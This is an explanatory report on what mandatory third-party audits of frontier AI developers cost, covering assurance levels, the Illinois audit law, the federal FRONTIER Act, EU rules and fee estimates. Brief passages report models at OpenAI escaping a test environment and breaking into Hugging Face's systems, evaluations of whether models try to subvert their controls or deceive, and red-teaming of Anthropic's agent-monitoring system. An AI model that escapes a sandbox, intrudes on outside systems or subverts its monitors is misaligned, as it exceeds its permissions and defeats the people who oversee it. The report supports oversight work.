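# What mandatory third-party audits of AI models cost developers and the firms that deploy their models

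## What a third-party audit is and how models reach the firms that use them

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent organisation checks the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The audits discussed here are of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the most capable level. They sell access to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many other firms build products on. So far, outsiders have mostly examined these developers by invitation. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, makes audits compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ..." (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The first audits are due from 2028.

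An audit costs money and takes up the developer's staff time. The developer receives the bill, but it may be able to pass some of the cost on to its paying customers, many of them firms that use its models in their own products or operations. How much it can pass on depends partly on what the auditor does and partly on how a model gets from the developer to the people who use it.

### Audits, evaluations and internal reviews

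People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outsiders. That term is too broad for a discussion of cost, since it covers both two weeks of testing and a year of inspection.

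A plan for frontier AI auditing published in January 2026 uses stricter definitions. Evaluating means measuring or analysing some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verifying means confirming that a particular claim is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company stated. An auditor is a qualified party who does both systematically, examining an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and then tells others how far they can rely on them. Under the plan, the auditor in a frontier AI audit must also be a third party and have deep, secure access to non-public information.

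Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, a document promising to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to hold back any model that exceeds a set threshold until safeguards are in place. The model evaluation is the test itself, in which biologists question the model and score its answers. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer kept its promise. The auditor finds out whether staff ran the test before the release, whether they tested the version that customers later received, and whether the result reached the person with the authority to stop the launch and that person applied the rule. The auditor may repeat some of the tests, but much of the evidence comes from records and interviews.

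A developer could pass such an audit with a poor framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep the risk down if everyone followed it. The paper also calls an outside check a "review" when the standard is voluntary, often one the company set for itself, and an "audit" when the standard is a legal one. The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the section of the law that the auditor checks compliance with also requires the developer to publish a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to have independent outsiders conduct model evaluations, which is a narrower job.

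Internal review is a third activity, and every frontier developer does some of it. Employees can see nearly everything, but they work for a company that wants to ship the product, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an internal report is candid. Outside testers have traditionally had less of a stake in the result but very little access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement from November 2026 that combines outside reviewers with inside access. Staff of Transluce, an independent research group, are to spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI wrote and ran the evaluations, and Transluce's staff judge their scope and quality.

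The January 2026 plan gives a further reason to examine more than a single model. A finding about one part of a company can be correct and still mislead about the whole. The developer may defend its public service well but store the model's trained parameters on a poorly defended internal server. It may also change a filter, a tool or a hidden instruction the week after the tests, so that customers use a system that nobody outside the company has examined. To rule out such errors, the auditor has to examine the whole organisation and keep examining it, which makes an audit much more expensive than a test.

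### The four AI Assurance Levels

The same researchers proposed a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit gives, called the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what the auditor sees at each level, what the auditor still has to accept without proof, and how feasible the researchers considered each level at the start of 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
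|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | Feasible; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
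| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with their training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, physical inspection of hardware and unannounced visits by separate teams | That no one has a wholly new way to evade detection and that well-studied cryptography holds | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

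An API is the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. An auditor with only API access is in much the same position as a customer, but with more settings to try. After a few weeks at AAL-1, the auditor can report finding no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. After some months at AAL-2, the auditor can report rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and confirming that managers followed the release rule for a given model. Both levels are good at catching mistakes and carelessness, but neither would reliably catch a developer that set out to hide something. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch that kind of deception. The researchers recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

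*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the access required at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature. It also describes AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets baseline conditions for outside evaluators. An evaluator can meet AEF-1 without any access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

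Practice in late 2026 lies between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Most outside evaluators still test models through an API, as Charnock and colleagues report, but a few have begun to work inside the companies. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI after models there escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

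Larger engagements followed in the autumn, and they are the closest thing so far to an AAL-2 audit, though still well short of one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo, one of the four, will send a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is two person-years of labour, compared with three person-weeks for METR's first visit to Anthropic. Four months is long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, while AAL-2 also covers how the company governs and secures itself. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;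 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

Audits cost more at higher levels because the auditor has to check things that a lower-level auditor assumes. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the company's word that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. At AAL-2, the auditor takes a statistical fingerprint of the tested model and compares it with the model in service. To check for secret training runs, the auditor needs an account of how the company uses its computing hardware, and at AAL-4 also needs to inspect the hardware itself, sometimes destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Higher levels also require more kinds of specialist, and the work moves from a single small team to several accredited firms.

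The developer's own effort grows too. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers' fees usually rise with the time they spend, and that the developer's staff must give interviews while its lawyers oversee which documents are shared. The scale's creators guessed, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top level would cost several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, though they expect that rising stakes could justify spending the savings on more scrutiny.

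At AAL-3, the money for an audit must come from a source other than the company being audited, to protect the auditor's independence. A levy on all developers could fund the audit, or a government could, in which case taxpayers would pay what customers or shareholders might otherwise have paid.

### From the developer to the final customer

Another hypothetical but ordinary case is a software company that makes a customer-service assistant for online shops. The assistant runs on a foundation model that the company did not train.

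1. The developer trains the model. It pays for researchers, chips and electricity, and under an audit law it pays the auditor too.
2. The software company buys access. It can pay the developer directly for use of the API, usually by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Or it can buy the same model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, in which case it pays the cloud provider, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the developer.
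3. The software company writes instructions for the model, connects it to the shops' order records and sells the finished assistant. An online shop pays it a monthly fee, or a fee for each conversation.
4. A shopper asks the assistant about a late parcel and pays nothing for the answer. The shop recovers the expense, if it recovers it at all, in the price of its goods.

The software company and the shop are both deploying firms, since each uses another company's model in its products or operations. Developers also sell their own chatbots directly to households and offices, competing with some of the firms that buy from them. Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on hardware of their choice, so a software company that uses one pays for computing but may pay the developer nothing. A developer that charges nothing for a model can't recover an audit fee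 through its price. Under some laws, a deploying firm that retrains a model may become a downstream modifier, which takes on part of a developer's duties and has its own compliance costs.

Each firm in this chain pays the one above it and receives the audit report from it. The report can be useful to the software company, which may have little view into the model it builds on, as Homewood and colleagues note of downstream developers generally. But the auditor examined the developer. The software company wrote the assistant's instructions, linked it to the order records and shaped how it responds to angry customers, and no one has audited that work. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside an auditor's scope. Her firm sells assessments of this kind, so it stands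 to gain when buyers ask for thorough ones, but the warning fits the AAL-1 case well.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and pass-through

Three terms from economics help trace who pays for an audit. A *fixed cost* does not change with the amount sold. A bakery pays the same rent whether it sells a hundred loaves or a thousand. The *marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit, such as the fuel and wear for one more taxi trip. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost increase that a seller adds to its price. If more expensive milk adds ten cents to the cost of a latte and the café raises its price by six, pass-through is 60 per cent.

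An audit fee is mostly a fixed cost. It varies with the depth of the audit and the number of weeks it takes, but not with the number of requests that customers send to the model. If a developer pays $1 million for a year's audit, the fee comes to a tenth of a cent per request over a billion requests, and a thousandth of a cent over a hundred billion. The computing needed to answer requests is the marginal cost of the business, because the developer incurs it again with each request. Some audit work may fall between the two. A law that required a fresh review for every new model would make the bill grow with the number of releases, and the continuous monitoring of AAL-3 could use more computing as traffic grows.

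A seller setting a price looks first at what one more sale will cost and what buyers will pay, so a fee that is the same at any price may not affect the price it chooses. A developer might then absorb the fee as lower profit. It might instead raise the price of its API, and the software company would have to decide whether to absorb the increase or pass it on to the shop, which would face the same decision about its shoppers. Charnock and colleagues note that the time developers and evaluators spend on an assessment may also slow or displace other work.

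Who ends up paying for an audit that the law imposes on the developer? Economists have long studied this question with taxes. When a city taxes landlords, for example, tenants may pay part of the tax through their rent. With audits, the legislature imposes the cost on a handful of very large companies, whose customers include many smaller ones.

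## Which laws require audits, and of whom

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to buy an audit. A bill in Congress would require more auditing of the biggest developers and would probably override the Illinois rule. The European Union has taken a partial step, with a voluntary code that supplements a binding law. The cost of any of these measures to a developer depends largely on five provisions: which companies the measure covers, how often the auditor reports, what the auditor checks, who may do the audit, and whether the developer must wait for the result before releasing a new model.

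### The Illinois Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden).

A developer needs an auditor if it has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a retail group whose shops took in more than $500 million would need an auditor if it trained such a model. A start-up that had spent billions of dollars on training but had revenue of only $300 million would not need one, though it would still have to publish a report on each new model and tell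 the state about serious safety incidents. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Act covers.

A developer that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. The requirement to write and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would find almost no record of compliance. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January.

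The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. That section also requires a public report before or with each release, regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and truthful statements about how the developer manages those risks. The auditor must explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Nobody has to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The developer writes the framework, and each specific promise in it is one more thing to check, so a developer with a vague framework may pay less for its audit.

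Illinois does not license auditors. Any third party may audit a developer if it has demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer consulting or testing could also audit it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the findings.

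The access rules could greatly affect the price of an audit. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but make the review take longer. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, although internal controls would be hard to assess from documents alone. It also sets no assurance level. These omissions leave a developer and its auditor wide room to agree on how thorough and expensive the audit will be.

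Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. These penalties are small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The AAL scale's creators guessed that a basic AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the maximum first penalty would be roughly two to three times the audit fee. Developers may comply more to protect their reputation and meet customers' expectations than to avoid the fine.

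From 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits, each large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay the state its "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the Act, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The Illinois General Assembly did not say whether the shares are equal or follow revenue. The state has not yet shown what its costs will be. As an invented example, if administration cost $2 million a year and eight developers registered, equal shares would be $250,000 each, close to the low end of the guess for a basic audit. A developer that fails to file, or files false information, can owe $1,000 a day.

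Developers don't have to wait for the annual audit before releasing a model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model, and must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, even if none did. The Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee, but neither condition requires a judgment about the model's safety.

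### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they and four colleagues introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees the same day.

The bill sorts companies into three tiers. As in Illinois, a *frontier developer* is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, but doesn't need an auditor. A *large frontier developer* has also had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large frontier developer*, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. All these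 figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

The federal bill counts a company as a large developer only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A start-up that earns $40 million a year and spends $500 million a year on AI would qualify, because over three years it takes in $120 million and spends $1.5 billion, although it is far below the Illinois line. If the retail group spends $200 million a year on AI, its three-year total is $600 million, and it would not need a federal audit however much its shops earn. It would need one if meeting either test were enough. The Commerce Department could later raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

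For a large developer, the audit closely resembles the Illinois one. It is annual, starting within a year of enactment, and much of the wording on competence, independence, fees and publication is the same. Its scope is slightly narrower, covering compliance with the developer's framework but not the law's other duties. However, the auditor has broader access than in Illinois and can ask for records, staff and systems as well as documents. This makes a review of documents alone harder to justify and probably adds hours for both sides.

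A very large developer must do all this and also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. Unlike a compliance auditor, the IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. They must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO therefore has to estimate the probability and size of disasters that have never happened, as well as the model's benefits, which is much harder than checking whether staff followed a written rule. The assessment also covers unreleased models that the developer uses internally.

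The IVO works continuously and reports at least once every six months. Each report starts a short timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
2. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

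A very large developer would therefore receive at least three outside reports in an ordinary year, one from the compliance auditor and two from the IVO, plus two signed opinions. The IVO must also issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the government can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a substantial change to a model. These additional reports and assessments could make the cost grow with the number of releases. The bill does not specify whether one organisation may act as both compliance auditor and IVO, which would spare the developer from explaining its systems twice. Conflict-of-interest rules, which the government would still have to write, might settle that.

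To obtain a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. The bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Ordinary compliance auditors get no such protection and may charge for the risk. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work, so a shortage of assessors would delay the duty and its cost.

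An earlier draft of the bill would have required the more expensive kind of assessment from more developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page June draft that included an audit requirement. Roll Call (2026) reported that this draft would have required every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO to check both compliance and adequacy twice a year. The July bill requires a yearly compliance audit for most of these developers and an IVO assessment only for companies with billions in revenue.

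Penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. The maximum for breaking the transparency and audit rules is $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer that went a month without a required auditor could owe $30 million, so ignoring the duty would not be cheaper than complying. Large developers would also pay a registration fee to cover the government's cost of running the register.

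As in Illinois, a developer could release a model without waiting for an audit. But the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so a bad finding could take a model off the market. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and the penalty for violating either is up to $10 million a day.

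If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing, or incident reporting. That would appear to remove the Illinois audit requirement and the core of the California and New York laws. The bill does not define "new", so a state might argue that its existing duties survive, although the ban on enforcement weakens that argument. States would keep their power over child safety, deploying firms' use of AI, and their own purchases of AI systems.

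If federal law doesn't override Illinois's, the state's emergency management agency can still reduce duplication by designating a federal law as equivalent, which allows developers to comply with that law instead. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, including audits of incident reporting. The federal compliance audit, which covers only the developer's own framework, may not qualify.

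Congress looks unlikely to pass AI legislation soon. On 15 September, St. George (2026) wrote in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

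### Other federal proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), one of two proposals the company has made, called for frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois and federal figure, by companies with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A developer with no sales would therefore still need an evaluator if its research spending and training compute exceeded those thresholds. Under the plan, the government could block or delay a dangerous model.

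In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence under the draft. Dropping the licence would spare evaluators the cost of applying for one and let more of them compete for the work, but it would also remove the government's main control over their quality. The article also reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can act first, and the developer goes to court afterwards. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to revise.

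Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a different bill, which it described as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not released the text, so it was not publicly known whether the bill would require audits.

A 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would affect release dates much more. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them. The government would do the testing, so this would not be a third-party audit of the Illinois kind. The main expense for developers could be the delay, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits to go on sale. Two months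 of lost revenue could easily exceed an auditor's fee.

The executive branch has so far preferred a voluntary system for assessments, which it promised in a June 2026 executive order. In September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that the Trump administration faced criticism for keeping the details private.

### California and New York

The two states that legislated before Illinois both considered requiring audits but left them out. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 1 January 2026, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, originally required audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Newsom approved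 SB 53, titled *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but not to hire an auditor to check that they do.

Legislators also dropped an annual audit from New York's RAISE Act before passing it. Advocates had sought outside audits in both states, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Levi and colleagues report that both laws use the same thresholds as Illinois, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and that New York adds a test of more than $100 million in computing costs. All three laws therefore cover broadly the same companies. Because these companies already have to write frameworks for the other two states, the Illinois audit is their main new expense.

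New York may still reverse its decision. A bill in the state legislature would amend the law to provide for outside verification that developers comply with their frameworks. It defines the verifier as an unaffiliated party that the developer retains. An Assembly version has the same text.

California has meanwhile turned to the supply of auditors. In July 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined SB 813, which would create a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. One set would test whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and a more advanced set would recognise systems that go well beyond them. The committee noted that California had not yet enacted an independent audit requirement. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813*, would have had an existing state agency select and regulate IVOs by 2028.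 The June version of the companion bill, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, would set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. By 10 September MLex was referring to both measures as laws and contrasted their focus on standards and infrastructure with the Illinois mandate. The measures could make audits easier to buy and compare, including for developers that need one for Illinois.

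### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets legally binding duties. One way for developers to show that they meet them is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

The AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may do the testing itself.

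Only the Code provides for outside evaluators. In Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

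Developers pay the Illinois audit fee once a year however many models they release, whereas the European expense of outside testing arises with each model that is riskier than its predecessors, and may arise separately for each kind of risk. A developer that releases capable models often will therefore pay more often. Timing also matters more than in the American audits, because signatories commit to completing their risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market. No official has to approve the result, but a slow evaluator can delay a launch.

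A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, makes no commitment to hire evaluators, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that its methods are adequate. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

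### The measures compared

| Measure | Status | Developers covered | What an outsider must check | How often | Who may do it | Does release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Compliance with the framework, reporting and honesty duties; internal controls | Yearly | Any competent third party with no financial interest | No |
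| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Introduced July 2026; no House vote by mid-September | Over 10^26 operations; over 36 months, both more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Compliance with the framework; internal controls | Yearly | As in Illinois | No, but the government could suspend a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Same bill | As above, but more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | All of the above, plus whether safeguards are adequate | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment with reports at least every six months | Licensed IVO for the assessment | Same |
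| Anthropic's October draft | Published by Politico in October 2026; under revision | June framework: over 10^25 operations, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | June framework: independent evaluation | Not settled | Evaluators without a licence | No, unless a court agrees that catastrophe is imminent |
| EU AI Act | Binding; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Nothing by default; the Commission can send its own experts | When the Commission decides | Commission or experts it appoints | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
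| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model's systemic risks, with two exemptions | Per model | Qualified independent evaluators | In practice yes, where an evaluation is due |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue | Nothing; audit duty removed | – | – | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; amendment proposed | As in California, plus over $100 million computing cost | Nothing; audit duty removed | – | – | No |

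## What a developer spends on an audit

No developer has yet paid for an audit under the Illinois Act. The closest evidence of what one would cost comes from outside assessments that developers have allowed voluntarily. These show the amount of work better than the price, because some assessors charge nothing.

The fullest public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them more complete records. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $22,000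 for each day that each investigator spent on site.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions about what the AI agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. An Illinois auditor has to assess a developer's internal controls, so six days would probably not be enough.

Other assessments vary widely in size:

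| Assessment | Outside staff | Time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Under way | Risk assessments, with employee-like access |
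| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A team | 6 weeks on site | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |

None of the five is a compliance audit, and all of them concern only part of what a developer does.

### Fees and staff time

An auditor's fee depends mainly on hours, which rise with the audit's scope and assurance level, but contract terms can raise it too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that developers and evaluators have discussed a rule that people embedded at one lab may not work at another at the same time. Developers want to keep trade secrets from reaching their rivals, but under such a rule an auditor would have to recover an embedded specialist's whole salary from one client instead of splitting it between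 two.

In Illinois, developers pay the audit fee every year. The second audit may cost less than the first because the auditor already knows how the company works, but a developer that changes auditors loses that saving.

Few developers would buy a formal opinion on compliance unprompted, so most of the fee is a cost of the law. Developers already use outsiders for related work. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, and Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. One of the four outside groups at OpenAI is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,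 remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. An Illinois auditor could save some hours by using the results of such projects as evidence, but would still have to reach a separate opinion on whether the developer kept its promises.

The developer's own staff also have to help. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents take little work beyond a lawyer's check. Written answers take longer, and interviews use the time of the people the developer can least spare. In the summer, OpenAI researchers answered METR's questions and gathered data for it while their company was still investigating the same incident.

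Suppose a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day. If each of the nine researchers gave METR two days, their time cost roughly $72,000, less than a fifth of the value of the computing. Both the $1 million and the two days are invented. The estimate also omits the work the researchers would otherwise have finished that week, which could be worth more to the company than their pay.

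An audit takes more staff time when records are poor. A company that writes down each release decision as it makes it can give the auditor a file. Otherwise, staff have to reconstruct the decision from memory, and the auditor has to ask several people the same questions. Laws in California and New York already require developers to follow their own frameworks, so a careful developer would keep most of these records without an audit. Each audit adds the expense of explaining them to an outsider.

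The subject of the audit affects both fees and staff time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of a company's governance. The paper is about internal auditors, but outside auditors would do much the same work. It rates model audits as high in cost because they need scarce specialists, secure access to the model and repeated testing. It rates governance audits as low because the methods are well established and need few special tools. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on measured costs. They suggest that the Illinois audit, which largely covers governance and records, is one of the cheaper kinds. The IVO assessment in the FRONTIER Act would have to cover all three subjects. Gomez and colleagues expect such a combined audit to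 cost the most in total, with some savings from reusing evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the plan that introduced the AI Assurance Levels, recommends scheduling audit work according to how soon the results go out of date. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps replacing it, while governance changes slowly. The plan therefore calls for periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, further reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. On that schedule, the cost of auditing governance would be roughly the same each year, while the cost of auditing models would grow with the number of releases.

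### Secure access for outsiders

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and workspace. Desks and laptops are cheap, but supervision could cost more, since one measure Reuters described is having lab employees observe the evaluators as they work. If one employee watched a team full time for four months, the developer would lose a third of a person-year.

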